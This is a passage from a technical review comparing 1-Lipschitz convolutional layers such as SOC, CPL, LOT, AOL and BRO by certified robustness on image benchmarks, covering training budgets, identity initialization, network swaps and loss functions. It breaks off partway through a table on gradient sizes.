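SOC has the highest certified accuracy on both CIFAR datasets, LOT on Tiny ImageNet and CPL on Imagenette. CPL is the most consistent, with one first place, two second places and a fourth. Cayley is last or tied for last on three of the four datasets. AOL does better on Tiny ImageNet, where it comes third, than on CIFAR-10. SLL does worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, and Prach and colleagues suspect that it works less well when there are many classes.

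The ranking by clean accuracy is similar, although Cayley does slightly better. On CIFAR-10, the best clean accuracies range from 73.7% for AOL to 76.9% for SOC.

The ranking depends strongly on network size, but comparing only each layer's best size hides this. At XS, the smallest size, LOT has the highest certified accuracy on all three datasets where Prach and colleagues trained networks of that size. On Tiny ImageNet, it reaches 20.8%, compared with 18.9% for the runners-up, CPL and SOC. At size M, LOT is last on CIFAR-10 with 58.7%, because it completes so few epochs. At size L, it does not fit into memory.

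### Shorter budgets and the best network size

With less time, both the order and the best sizes change:

| Layer | CIFAR-10, 2 hours | CIFAR-10, 10 hours | Imagenette, 2 hours | Imagenette, 10 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 60.3 (M) | **66.0** (M) | 50.4 (M) | 72.2 (M) |
| CPL | **61.6** (M) | 64.7 (M) | **73.5** (M) | **80.3** (M, L) |
| LOT | 59.6 (XS) | 62.7 (XS) | 55.7 (S) | 75.6 (S) |
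| SLL | 59.8 (S) | 61.5 (M) | 62.0 (M) | 74.3 (M) |
| AOL | 57.9 (S) | 61.0 (S) | 64.3 (M) | 75.8 (M) |
| BCOP | 57.9 (M) | 59.9 (M) | 15.6 (M) | 71.3 (M) |
| Cayley | 58.1 (S) | 60.2 (M) | 45.4 (S) | 71.5 (S) |

After two hours of training on CIFAR-10, CPL is ahead of SOC. SOC overtakes it by ten hours, but improves only from 66.0% to 66.3% between 10 and 24 hours. No layer type gets its best result at size L after two or ten hours, but three do after 24 hours. Between 2 and 24 hours, the largest SOC network improves from 46.2% to 65.4%, and the largest SLL network from 38.9% to 62.3%. The largest CPL network already reaches 59.1% after two hours, because CPL is the fastest layer at that size.

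After 24 hours of training, size M has the best score in 15 of the 28 combinations of layer and dataset and ties for best in one more. Under a time limit, a larger network makes fewer passes over the training images, so it is not necessarily better.

Prach and colleagues argue that all seven layers have comparable expressive power and would reach similar accuracy if trained to convergence. They fix the training time instead because the training loss falls only about logarithmically with the number of epochs. The Imagenette results fit this argument, since the gap between the best and the worst layer shrinks from 58 points after two hours to 9 after ten and 6.6 after 24. On CIFAR-10, however, the gap grows from 3.7 points after two hours to 6.1 after ten, then falls to 5.2 after 24.

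### Larger images

SOC drops from first place on CIFAR to fifth on Imagenette, while BCOP rises to second. Prach and colleagues attribute this to the larger images, which increase the computation in SOC's repeated convolutions but not the computation that BCOP, AOL and SLL do on their kernels.

The epoch counts do not support this explanation very well. At size M, SOC completes 55% as many epochs as AOL on CIFAR and 63% as many on Imagenette, where loading the images slows every layer. SOC's training speed relative to AOL is therefore no lower on Imagenette than on CIFAR, at least at this size. SOC completes more epochs than BCOP on Imagenette (68 against 51 in two hours at size M), yet BCOP scores 1.7 points higher after 24 hours.

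LOT also counts against the explanation. Prach's thesis lists it among the methods whose calculations are independent of image resolution, but the computation on LOT's parameters grows with the image. At size S, LOT completes fewer epochs on Imagenette than any other layer, yet it reaches 79.6%, higher than every other layer of that size except CPL, which reaches 80.8%.

Depth may matter more than resolution. The Imagenette network has 40 convolutions in its blocks, compared with 25 for CIFAR. Xu, Li and Li (2022), who introduced LOT, trained SOC and LOT networks of different depths on CIFAR-10. Between 15 and 40 layers, certified accuracy at 36/255 fell from 63.0% to 59.0% for SOC, but only from 63.8% to 63.5% for LOT. Only their LOT networks had skip connections. If SOC trains poorly at 40 layers even on small images, depth alone could explain its weak result on Imagenette.

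The Imagenette runs also differ from the CIFAR runs in width, batch size, data augmentation and the number of tuning runs. They show which layers did well in one deep, narrow network for 256×256 images. CPL's lead is fairly convincing because it holds at every size and budget, but the order of the layers behind it is much less certain.

### Does acting as the identity explain the ranking?

Prach and colleagues propose that the main factor in certified accuracy is how easily a layer can represent the identity map. They sort the layers into three groups. CPL, SLL and SOC can behave like skip connections. AOL and LOT do this less naturally but start training at or near the identity. BCOP and Cayley do neither, so they expect these two to do worst.

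The proposed mechanism involves MaxMin, which preserves the length of gradients but can bring two inputs closer together. For example, it sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to (1, 0). If the next layer is the identity, every pair is already sorted, so the following MaxMin changes nothing. If the next layer mixes the channels, the following MaxMin sorts new pairs and more of the distance between images disappears. Different images then have similar activations and therefore similar scores, and small score differences mean small certified radii.

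A rough calculation gives the size of the effect. Take a very wide network with random orthogonal layers and no biases, and let $c$ be the correlation between the activations of two images. For a pair $(a,b)$, MaxMin keeps the sum $a+b$ and replaces the difference $a-b$ with its absolute value. Half of the signal therefore keeps its correlation, and the other half takes on the correlation (about zero) of the absolute values of two Gaussian variables:

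$$c\;\mapsto\;\frac12\left(c+\frac2\pi\Big(\sqrt{1-c^2}+c\,\arcsin c\Big)\right).$$

The share of the variance that survives is $1-c$. For unrelated images, which start with $c=0$, this share falls to 68% after one layer, 26% after five, 13% after ten and about 4% after 25. With identity layers it would stay at 68%. Training can reverse some of this loss, but a network that starts near the identity loses less in the first place.

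*1-Lipschitz Network Initialization for Certifiably Robust Classification Applications* (Juston, Norris and colleagues, 2025) describes a related problem for AOL and SLL. With random initial weights, the output of a deep network decays to zero, and changing the variance of the weights doesn't help. This is another reason to initialize layers to the identity, as AOL does in practice.

The results only partly support the three groups. BCOP and Cayley, the third group, trail the rest. Comparing each of the other five layers with each of these two on all four datasets gives 40 pairs, and the other layer wins 32 of them and ties two. But the results don't support placing the first group above the second. CPL, SLL and SOC beat AOL and LOT in only 12 of 24 pairs, and nine of those wins are on the two CIFAR datasets.

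The chosen learning rates also fit the idea. According to the technical appendix, a layer that falls back to the identity should tolerate large learning rates. SOC, for instance, divides its kernel by an upper bound on the norm. When that bound is loose, the kernel becomes small and the layer stays close to the identity. On CIFAR-10, the chosen rates were 0.03 to 0.08 for CPL and 0.04 to 0.09 for SLL, but only 0.008 to 0.02 for Cayley and 0.001 to 0.007 for BCOP.

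Several results fit less well:

- SLL has nearly the same form as CPL and can imitate a skip connection just as easily. It still ties for last on CIFAR-100 and comes sixth on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette.
- The Cayley formula gives the identity at zero weights, so Cayley arguably belongs in the first group. (Prach and colleagues used the original code, which differs from the published formula, so this may not hold for their version.)
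- When Prach and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 1×1 kernels throughout, SOC fell to 55.9%, behind AOL at 56.7% and BCOP at 56.1%. LOT was last with 54.9%, though they tested it only at the two smallest sizes. CPL stayed far ahead with 61.1%.

The experiment with 1×1 kernels is the strongest evidence against the identity explanation, because a layer's ability to act as the identity doesn't depend on its kernel size. Something about 3×3 kernels must help SOC and LOT in particular. Part of the reason may be that they let each layer cover more of the image. SOC's repeated 3×3 convolutions cover a much larger area than a single one, and LOT's orthogonalized kernel can spread over the whole image. Both lose this advantage with 1×1 kernels. But this can't be the whole reason, because Cayley's kernels spread in the same way and Cayley does badly with either kernel size.

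Adding a skip connection to an existing layer tests the idea more directly. Xu and colleagues first suggested the explanation after replacing each LOT layer $f(x)$ with the average of $x$ and $f(x)$ in a 20-layer network. LOT's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 62.1% to 63.5%. The same change barely affected SOC, which went from 61.9% to 61.8%. They point out that SOC's series begins with $x+L\star x$, so each layer already contains something like a skip connection. They also plotted the loss around a trained LOT network and found it much smoother with the skip connections than without.

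*Scaling-up Diverse Orthogonal Convolutional Networks with a Paraunitary Framework* (2021) reports a far larger effect in a 22-layer network with another kind of orthogonal convolution. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 under an attack of radius 36/255 was 59.2% without skip connections and 76.5% with additive ones. When the network had skip connections, four initialization methods, including the identity, gave results within about one point of each other. These accuracies were measured against one attack and are not certified.

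Skip connections therefore help deep orthogonal networks, and starting near the identity probably helps those without them. This makes the explanation plausible for BCOP and Cayley, but it doesn't account for the order of the other five. Training the same layer in the same network from an identity start and from a random one would test the explanation. Prach and colleagues name initialization as an open question. The 2021 work describes how to choose the pieces of a BCOP-like kernel so that they cancel out at the start, which would make the experiment possible for BCOP.

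### Vanishing gradients and slow layers as alternative causes

Designers usually make layers orthogonal to keep gradients from vanishing, as Singla (2022) explains in *Improved techniques for deterministic l2 robustness*. AOL, CPL and SLL only limit the spectral norm or the Lipschitz constant, but Prach and colleagues see no sign that they train worse as a result. CPL ranks second on CIFAR-10 and first on Imagenette, while orthogonal layers rank first, third and last on CIFAR-10.

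This is evidence that orthogonality does not decide the ranking. The comparison reports final accuracy for the three non-orthogonal layers but not gradient sizes, so it doesn't prove that their gradients don't vanish. Prach and colleagues measured gradients for Sandwich, which is also not orthogonal. In a size XS network, the gradient norm fell from 0.18 at the last layer to 0.0000003 at the first. A layer that can shrink its input may therefore still fail to train, depending on its design.

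They also reject the idea that slow layers lose because they complete fewer epochs, pointing out that SOC and LOT did well despite being slow. The smallest networks support this most clearly. On CIFAR-10, LOT reaches 59.6% after 222 epochs in two hours. AOL reaches only 59.1% after about 10,000 epochs in 24 hours, so no plausible increase in its speed would let it catch up.

Slow training clearly limits accuracy at larger sizes. LOT's certified accuracy at size M rises from 45.7% to 54.7% and then 58.7% as the training-time budget grows, and it is probably still far from its limit. LOT ranks well overall because the comparison counts its best size, which is small. SOC is only moderately slow and trains much faster than BCOP. The results rule out speed as the main cause of the ranking, but speed could still be why LOT and Cayley stop improving with size.

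Prach and Lampert (2023) observe in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* that 1-Lipschitz networks generally have more trouble fitting the training data than generalizing from it. If so, layers differ mostly in how easily they train, which makes the learning rate, initialization and optimizer especially important.

### How firm the ranking is

The tables contain one number per setting and no error bars, so each number seems to come from a single run. Some irregularities suggest how much runs can vary. On CIFAR-10, the size S network with CPL scores 61.1% after both 2 and 10 hours, and 64.2% after 24. The other three CPL sizes all gain at least three points between 2 and 10 hours, so another 10-hour run at size S might score about two points higher. AOL at the same size gets slightly worse between 10 and 24 hours.

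The limited size of the test set adds further uncertainty. With CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images, a certified accuracy of 66% has a standard error of about half a point. SOC's 1.1-point lead over CPL is therefore weak evidence at best of a real difference, as is LOT's 0.7-point lead over SOC on Tiny ImageNet. The gap of about five points between SOC and Cayley on CIFAR-10 is much harder to attribute to chance.

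Tuning on two-hour runs is a bigger problem for slow layers. On Tiny ImageNet, LOT at size M completes only five epochs in two hours, and the learning rate that works best for five epochs may be a poor choice for sixty. In an extreme case, BCOP at size L on Imagenette scores 9.8% at every budget, about what guessing gives with ten classes. Its learning rate is 0.07, while the smaller BCOP networks on Imagenette use 0.002 or less. Probably none of the 12 trial runs learned anything in 16 epochs, so the search picked a setting more or less at random, and the longer runs used it too.

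The search range for the learning rate may also have been too narrow, and rates outside it could have given better results. Several of the learning rates chosen for CPL and SLL are at or just below the upper limit of 0.1. The rates chosen for Cayley at size M on Imagenette and BCOP at size L on Tiny ImageNet are at the lower limit of 0.0001.

Poor tuning also seems to have lowered the result for SOC in size S on CIFAR-10. It scores 53.2% after two hours, below both the XS network (55.1%) and the M network (60.3%). Its learning rate is 0.02, compared with 0.05 for XS and 0.07 for M. On CIFAR-100, where the search gave size S a learning rate of 0.09, the same network scores higher than both XS and M.

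CPL has numerical problems that are not visible in its scores. In long runs its weights sometimes turned into invalid numbers, and Prach and colleagues then restarted training with a different random seed. They have no valid result for size S on CIFAR-100 with 10 or 24 hours of training. Part of the cause may be the initialization, which they took from SLL because the CPL paper does not specify one. In the experiment with 1×1 kernels, CPL failed at two of the four sizes by 24 hours, and SLL failed at three.

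All scores are also for a single radius, and both the loss and the tuning were chosen for that radius. Published results suggest that the ranking could change at larger radii, where AOL does much better relative to CPL. Depth was fixed for each dataset, and all networks were trained with SGD. Prach and colleagues list depth, batch size, the optimizer and stronger data augmentation as factors that might change the ranking.

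Prach and Lampert, who worked on the comparison with two others, had also designed AOL, and every layer was trained with the loss they had developed for it. This could have favoured AOL, but AOL finished in the lower half on CIFAR-10 and never came first. According to the thesis, Fabio Brau, who had no part in AOL, led the implementation of the methods and the experiments on robust classification. Bias towards AOL therefore seems a smaller concern than the tuning.

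### Which layer Prach and colleagues recommend

They choose CPL by default because it combines high certified accuracy with low training time and memory use. They also consider it the most promising layer for higher-resolution images. The results support this recommendation at every budget, although long runs can produce invalid numbers and may need to be restarted.

They suggest SOC when plenty of computing power is available and neither training nor inference has to be fast. SOC beats CPL by 1.1 points on CIFAR-10, 1.7 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on Tiny ImageNet, but trails it by 4 points on Imagenette. SOC may be worth the extra computation for low-resolution images.

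"1-Lipschitz Layers Compared: Memory, Speed, and Certifiable Robustness" recommends AOL or BCOP when inference time is crucial. AOL is the safer choice of the two. After 24 hours of training, their certified accuracies are within 0.2 percentage points of each other on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Imagenette, but AOL is 3.8 points ahead on Tiny ImageNet. After two hours of training on Imagenette, AOL reaches 64.3% and BCOP 15.6%.

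Their guidelines don't recommend LOT for any use, presumably because of its training time and memory use. But LOT is worth considering for a network of a few million parameters. At size S, its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet is either higher than every other layer's or within 0.1 points of the best, even though it completes the fewest epochs on all three.

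## Swapping the layer inside a fixed network

Prach and colleagues built each network almost entirely from the layer they were testing. Lai and colleagues instead took LiResNet, a strong existing network, and replaced only the convolutions in its middle. They found much smaller differences between layers. BRO, which they had designed, ranked first.

### The LiResNet network

Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, designed LiResNet around a skip connection that does not loosen the Lipschitz bound. An ordinary residual block computes $x+g(x)$, where $g$ is a small network of two or three layers. If $g$ has Lipschitz constant $K$, the quick bound for the block is $1+K$. This bound is exact only if $g$ stretches some input as much as it can without changing its direction, which is unlikely for vectors with thousands of entries. LiResNet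 replaces $g$ with a single convolution and puts the activation after the sum:

$$r(x)=x+\mathrm{Conv}(x).$$

The sum of the input and its convolution is still linear, so it equals a single convolution. The program gets the kernel of this convolution by adding 1 to the central weight that connects each channel to itself. Power iteration can then estimate the norm of the whole block. Suppose the original convolution halves every vector and rotates it by a right angle. Adding the norms of the two terms gives a quick bound of 1.5 per block, or 130 over twelve blocks. The true norm of each block is $\sqrt{1+0.25}=1.118$, and the product over twelve blocks is 3.8.

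Lai and colleagues used a version with 83 million parameters. It starts with a stem, a Lip-reg convolution that turns the colour channels into 512 feature channels. The backbone has twelve residual blocks with 3×3 kernels, each followed by MaxMin. A neck then shrinks the image with a convolution over non-overlapping patches, and a dense layer compresses the result. The network ends with eight dense Cholesky layers of width 2,048, followed by a linear layer with one normalized weight vector per class.

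Hu and colleagues compared their block with plain convolutions and ordinary residual blocks. All networks had 256 channels in the backbone and used the same loss. The table gives the percentage certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 36/255.

| Backbone blocks | Plain convolution | Ordinary residual block | Linear residual block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 64.0 | 60.3 | 65.5 |
| 12 | 59.2 | 60.0 | 66.3 |
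| 18 | did not converge | 60.1 | 66.6 |

A linear residual block can represent the same functions as a plain convolution. The 7.1-point gap at twelve blocks therefore suggests that the skip connection makes the network easier to train rather than more expressive. This gap is larger than any between layer types in Lai and colleagues' experiments.

### Seven backbones in LiResNet

Lai and colleagues replaced the twelve backbone convolutions with each of six other layer types in turn and kept the rest of the network. They trained all seven networks with the same recipe, generated images and loss (logit annealing, which they also designed). Accuracies are in percent.

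| Backbone | Layers | Parameters | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, 36/255 | CIFAR-10, 108/255 | CIFAR-100, 36/255 | CIFAR-100, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRO | 12 | 68M | **87.2** | **78.3** | **54.5** | **49.1** | 27.2 |
| SOC | 12 | 83M | 86.6 | 78.2 | 54.1 | 48.9 | **27.8** |
| Lip-reg | 12 | 83M | 86.7 | 78.1 | 54.2 | 48.9 | 27.6 |
| Cayley | 6 | 68M | 86.7 | 77.7 | 54.3 | 48.7 | 27.5 |
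| SLL | 12 | 83M | 85.6 | 76.8 | 53.3 | 47.6 | 27.0 |
| Cholesky | 6 | 68M | 85.4 | 76.6 | 53.3 | 47.4 | 26.9 |
| LOT | 2 | 59M | 85.7 | 76.4 | 52.2 | 47.6 | 26.3 |

Lai and colleagues conclude that BRO is the best choice overall, but its lead is small. At 36/255 on CIFAR-10, BRO is 0.1 points ahead of SOC and 0.2 ahead of Lip-reg. Both gaps are smaller than the standard error of a single score, about 0.4 points, and the results have no error bars. On CIFAR-100, BRO drops to fourth place at 108/255. The table does support the weaker claim that BRO matches SOC and Lip-reg with 15 million fewer parameters.

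Lai and colleagues used fewer layers for LOT, Cayley and Cholesky because of memory limits, so only some rows can be compared directly. Cayley and Cholesky have the same depth and number of parameters, and Cayley scores 1.1 points higher on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 points higher on CIFAR-100. Among the three networks with 83 million parameters, SOC and Lip-reg score nearly the same, and SLL scores at least 1.3 points lower than both on each dataset.

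The missing layers probably lowered Cayley's score by less than a point. In Hu and colleagues' depth experiment, going from six to twelve linear residual blocks added 0.8 points on CIFAR-10. Lai and colleagues also trained a smaller BRO network on CIFAR-100, with six backbone layers, four dense layers and no generated images. It reached 39.7%, compared with 40.2% for the network with twelve backbone layers and eight dense layers. Gains of that size would still bring Cayley level with BRO on both datasets. The LOT result is harder to correct because neither experiment covered depths as low as two layers.

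Training time also differed, because every network trained for the same number of epochs and slower layers therefore received more GPU hours. The training recipe, including the initial learning rate of 0.001, came from earlier work on LiResNet. Lai and colleagues describe no separate tuning for each layer, whereas Prach and colleagues chose a learning rate for each layer and size. A shared recipe could favour Lip-reg, the layer the LiResNet team had developed it for, and BRO, the layer Lai and colleagues were developing.

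### Three orthogonal layers in LipConvNet

Lai and colleagues also swapped layers in LipConvNet, a lighter network that earlier work had used to test SOC and LOT. Their version has ten convolutions, all of the type under test, and five of them shrink the image. Memory limits did not force any change in depth. They trained each network for 200 epochs without generated images. The table gives certified accuracy (%) at 36/255.

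| Dataset | Initial channels | SOC | LOT | BRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 32 | 34.7 | **35.5** | 35.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 48 | 34.9 | 35.8 | **36.2** |
| CIFAR-100 | 64 | 35.5 | 36.1 | **36.7** |
| Tiny ImageNet | 32 | 26.5 | 27.9 | **28.1** |
| Tiny ImageNet | 48 | 27.1 | out of memory | **28.1** |
| Tiny ImageNet | 64 | 27.3 | out of memory | **28.4** |

SOC comes last in every row, and BRO beats it by 0.7 to 1.6 points across all six settings. The differences are again small, but more consistent than in LiResNet. Lai and colleagues repeated the experiment with an older loss, and the order of the layers stayed the same in every row. This makes it less likely that BRO won only because its designers had also designed the newer loss.

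LOT's lead over SOC depends on comparing them after equal epochs rather than equal training time. Based on measured epoch times, 200 epochs at 64 channels on CIFAR-100 take about 17 hours with LOT, 3.6 with BRO and 3 with SOC. LOT therefore gains 0.6 points over SOC but takes almost six times as long to train. With training time fixed, SOC could train for more epochs or use a wider network, and in Prach and colleagues' comparison it beat LOT on CIFAR-100 by 2.4 points. BRO's lead over SOC depends much less on this choice because the two take about as long to train.

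Depth has little effect on BRO in this network. Lai and colleagues tried 5, 10, 15 and 20 layers on CIFAR-100, and at each width the results differed by at most 0.7 points.

### Why the differences shrink and Cayley rises

SOC, LOT, SLL and Cayley appear in both the LiResNet swap and the equal-time comparison. Their certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 span 5.2 points in the equal-time comparison but only 1.8 in LiResNet. In both, SOC is the best of the four and SLL is third. LOT is second and Cayley last in the equal-time comparison, and they trade places in LiResNet. LOT's lower rank there is unsurprising, since it had only two backbone layers.

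The fixed parts of LiResNet probably explain much of the smaller spread. Twelve 3×3 convolutions with 512 channels have about 28 million parameters ($12\cdot9\cdot512^2$). The other 55 million are in the stem, neck, dense layers and head, which are the same in every network. In the LOT network, the tested layers have only about 5 million of the 59 million parameters, so its 76.4% mostly shows how well the rest of LiResNet works. In Prach and colleagues' size M network, by contrast, the 25 convolutions in the blocks have more than four fifths of the parameters.

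The spread between the four layers is smaller in LiResNet than in the equal-time comparison, even relative to the share of images that each network fails to certify. The worst layer fails on 8% more images than the best in LiResNet, and on 15% more in the equal-time comparison. Scores in LiResNet are higher, which leaves less room for differences, but this ceiling effect is not enough to explain the smaller spread.

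Training time does not explain Cayley's rise. Cayley came last in the equal-time comparison even though its best network, size S, completed about 2,600 epochs in 24 hours, compared with about 2,400 for SOC's best network, size M.

The generated images may have helped bring the layers' scores closer together. Lai and colleagues ran the seven-way swap only with these images, but they compared the BRO and Lip-reg networks both with and without them. On CIFAR-10, BRO's lead was already small without generated images, at 0.4 points, and was 0.2 points with them.

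*LipNeXt* suggests another possible reason. It reports that AOL, CPL and SLL layers become nearly orthogonal by the end of training, and layers that converge to similar weights should reach similar accuracy. This could apply to SLL, but it cannot explain why SOC, LOT and Cayley are closer in accuracy in LiResNet, because these three aim for orthogonality from the start in both experiments.

### Do the swapped backbones keep a skip connection?

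Cayley may have gained from a start closer to the identity map. An orthogonal layer $Q$ cannot simply take over LiResNet's skip connection, because $x+Qx$ can be twice as long as $x$. Lai and colleagues instead put the identity into BRO's free parameters. Before applying the BRO formula, they replace $V$ with

$$I+\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt L}\,V,$$

where $L$ is the number of backbone layers, $\alpha$ is a learned number and $I$ is the identity kernel. As long as the learned part is small, the resulting layer reverses the sign of $n$ channels and passes on the others almost unchanged. BRO still cannot represent the identity map, but it starts with very little mixing between channels.

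Lai and colleagues took this step from LiResNet and describe it only for BRO. They do not say whether LOT, Cayley, Cholesky, SLL and SOC received it too. If they did, the effect would differ from layer to layer:

- LOT and Cholesky would start close to the identity map, because both formulas return the identity when $V=I$.
- In Cayley, the added identity would cancel in $B-B^\top$. The factor $\alpha/\sqrt L$ would still shrink $B$ and so bring the layer closer to the identity.
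- SLL would suffer. With $W=I$ and no bias, it computes $x-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)=-|x|$, which discards the sign of every input.

This would fit both Cayley's good result and SLL's poor one, but it is a guess until someone checks the code or repeats the experiment. The gap between plain convolutions and linear residual blocks shows that such a change can matter a lot, at least for Lip-reg.

Brau and colleagues go further and say that Prach and colleagues' comparison proved empirically that the residual term in CPL and SLL improves performance. The comparison supports this for CPL at most, because it didn't test either layer without its residual term and SLL tied for last on CIFAR-100. In LiResNet, SLL also scores below SOC, Cayley and BRO, none of which has a separate residual term.

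### Two different results for SLL in LiResNet

Hu and colleagues had already put SLL into a LiResNet backbone with twelve blocks and 512 channels. They report in a footnote that SLL reached 59.5% on CIFAR-10 and 30.2% on CIFAR-100, compared with 66.9% and 38.3% for their own linear residual blocks. They conclude that the large published SLL network scores highly mainly because it has 236 million parameters.

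SLL trails Lip-reg on CIFAR-10 by 7.4 points in Hu and colleagues' experiment but by only 1.3 in Lai and colleagues', although the backbones have the same depth and width. Lai and colleagues added generated images, a different loss and about 34 million parameters in dense layers, and any of these could have helped SLL more than Lip-reg. The gap between two layers can therefore change by six points when other parts of the set-up change. That is more than the difference between the best and worst layers in either the equal-time comparison or the LiResNet swap.

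The two teams also disagree about whether orthogonal layers perform better than Lip-reg. Hu and colleagues found that Lip-reg performed better than orthogonal convolutions and took far fewer resources to train. In Lai and colleagues' table, the orthogonal layers BRO and SOC score slightly higher than Lip-reg. Each team found its own layer to be the best, and the margins of BRO and SOC over Lip-reg are too small to settle the question.

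The ranking of SOC and LOT varies just as much. SOC does better on CIFAR under equal time and in LiResNet, where LOT has only two layers. LOT does better in LipConvNet with equal epochs, and on Tiny ImageNet and Imagenette under equal time. BRO's advantage over SOC is the most consistent result, appearing in both networks at 36/255, although BRO's designers ran both experiments.

### Is Sandwich untrainable or the best layer?

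Prach and colleagues left Sandwich out of their comparison because its gradients vanished. The technical appendix of *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* lists the gradient norms in their smallest network, tested with batches of 32 images. The norm falls from 0.104 after the last of the five blocks to 0.0000003 before the first. Each block has five layers and shrinks the gradient by a factor of 10 to 15, so an average layer passes on about 60% of it.

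In *LDLT L-Lipschitz Network*, Juston, Sreenivas and colleagues (2025) reach a very different result, with Sandwich ranking first of six methods at all four certified radii they tested. The other five include two of their own methods, LDLT-R (with a skip connection) and LDLT-L (without one). Both start from a semidefinite condition for a block with several inner layers and factor the condition's matrix into triangular and diagonal parts. Formulas for the weights then keep the diagonal part free of negative eigenvalues.

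Juston and colleagues based the ranking on 121 tabular datasets, with no image data. The datasets come from the UCI repository, a public collection of classification problems in fields such as physics and biology, and have between 3 and 262 input features. Every network had four hidden layers and trained for at most 100 epochs with a cross-entropy loss. The table gives the average rank over all datasets, where 1 would mean first place on every dataset.

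| Method | Clean accuracy | 36/255 | 1 | Parameters, largest network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandwich | 2.57 | **2.02** | **1.91** | 1.52M |
| LDLT-R | 3.44 | 2.72 | 2.55 | 1.06M |
| Orthogonal | 3.83 | 3.42 | 3.47 | 0.69M |
| SLL | 3.62 | 3.43 | 3.31 | 1.08M |
| LDLT-L | **2.43** | 3.79 | 4.20 | 0.93M |
| AOL | 5.11 | 5.64 | 5.56 | 0.69M |

Sandwich's lead in certified accuracy over every other method is statistically significant. It is also credible because Juston and colleagues had no reason to favour a competitor's layer over their own. Sandwich and LDLT-L do not differ significantly in clean accuracy.

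Although the networks had equal widths, Sandwich had about twice as many parameters as AOL and the orthogonal layer, and 40% more than SLL in the largest network. The radii are also not directly comparable to those for images, because the effect of a change of 36/255 depends on how each dataset scales its features. AOL may have come last partly because of the loss used here, since Prach and Lampert trained it with a loss that includes an explicit margin.

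Depth could explain why the two findings differ. If each Sandwich layer passes on 60% of the gradient, 13% is left after four layers and about three millionths after 25. A four-layer network could then train well while Prach and colleagues' deeper network could not. Juston and colleagues say that adding layers left their rankings unchanged, which counts against this explanation, but they don't say how many layers they added.

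Sandwich can also learn from images. Wang and Manchester, who designed it, reported 24.7% certified accuracy on Tiny ImageNet at 36/255 with 39 million parameters. Figures collected by Lai and colleagues put the largest SLL network, with 1.1 billion parameters, at 23.2%. Sandwich can therefore be trained, and its vanishing gradients are a problem in a particular deep network. Whether it can compete with BRO or SOC on images is still unclear, because Lai and colleagues did not include it in either swap, and Juston and colleagues considered training on CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet prohibitively expensive.

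## How much of a reported gain comes from the loss function

The layer comparisons above each used the same loss for all layer types, but the networks in published tables were trained with different losses. In a 1-Lipschitz network, the loss largely determines which images get a large margin and which get none. Changing the loss alone can shift certified accuracy at 108/255 by 15 points, but at 36/255 most newer losses add less than two points.

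### Why plain cross-entropy is a poor fit

Cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers, is $-\log p_y$, where $y$ is the correct class and the probabilities $p_i=e^{s_i}/\sum_j e^{s_j}$ are computed from the scores $s_i$ by softmax. An ordinary network can reduce this loss towards zero by scaling up its scores, which the 1-Lipschitz constraint prevents.

In the earlier example, an image's correct class scores 0.80 and its runner-up scores 0.45. No perturbation of size 36/255 can change this prediction, but if the other eight classes score 0, softmax gives the correct class a probability of only 0.19. The gradient with respect to the correct score has size $1-p_y$, which is 0.81 here and 0.90 for an image with ten equal scores. The gradient is therefore almost as large for an image with a safe margin as for one with no margin.

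In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) blame this mismatch of scale for 1-Lipschitz networks' reputation for inaccuracy. Dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, so the constraint doesn't limit which classes a network can separate. To illustrate this, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100 with random labels.

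Their remedy is a temperature $t$ that divides the scores before softmax. (They write it as a factor $\tau=1/t$.) Dividing by $t$ turns an $L$-Lipschitz network into an $L/t$-Lipschitz one, as *LiST* points out, so a low temperature in training works like a larger Lipschitz constant. With two classes, a single score $f$ and a label $y=\pm1$, the loss at high temperature is approximately

$$\log 2-\frac{y f}{2t}.$$

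Minimizing this maximizes the average of $yf$, which is the average certified radius if misclassified images count as negative. Béthune and colleagues prove that a classifier that maximizes this average can be almost as bad as guessing, even when the classes don't overlap. At low temperatures, the loss rewards accuracy instead. With a well-chosen temperature or margin setting, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 87.2% for the BRO network trained on generated images, but such a setting lowers certified accuracy.

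Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021) make nearly the opposite complaint in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*. They argue that once cross-entropy is small, its gradient fades and the margin stops growing, even if the network could reach a larger one. Both complaints can be right because the balance depends on the size of the scores relative to the temperature.

### Cross-entropy with an offset and a temperature

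Prach and Lampert control both effects with two settings, an offset $u$ and a temperature $t$:

$$\ell=-t\,\log\frac{e^{(s_y-u)/t}}{e^{(s_y-u)/t}+\sum_{j\ne y}e^{s_j/t}}.$$

The correct score has to be $u$ higher to give the same loss. The temperature sets how abruptly the gradient fades once the margin passes $u$.

The equal-time comparison used $u=2\sqrt2\cdot36/255=0.399$ and $t=0.25$. For the example image, subtracting the offset $u$ lowers the correct class's score to $0.80-0.399=0.401$. Dividing the scores by $t$ gives 1.60 for the correct class, 1.80 for the runner-up and 0 for the other eight. The exponentials are 4.97, 6.05 and 1 for each of the other eight, so $p_y=4.97/19.02=0.26$. The loss is $-0.25\log0.26=0.34$ and the gradient has size 0.74. Without the offset, $p_y$ would be 0.64 and the gradient would have size 0.36.

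With two classes, the size of the gradient depends only on the margin $M$ and equals $1/(1+e^{(M-u)/t})$. The table gives its value for images that just reach each of the usual radii.

| Certified radius | Margin | Plain cross-entropy | $u=0.399$, $t=0.25$ | $u=\sqrt2$, $t=0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 36/255 | 0.200 | 0.45 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 72/255 | 0.399 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.98 |
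| 108/255 | 0.599 | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.96 |
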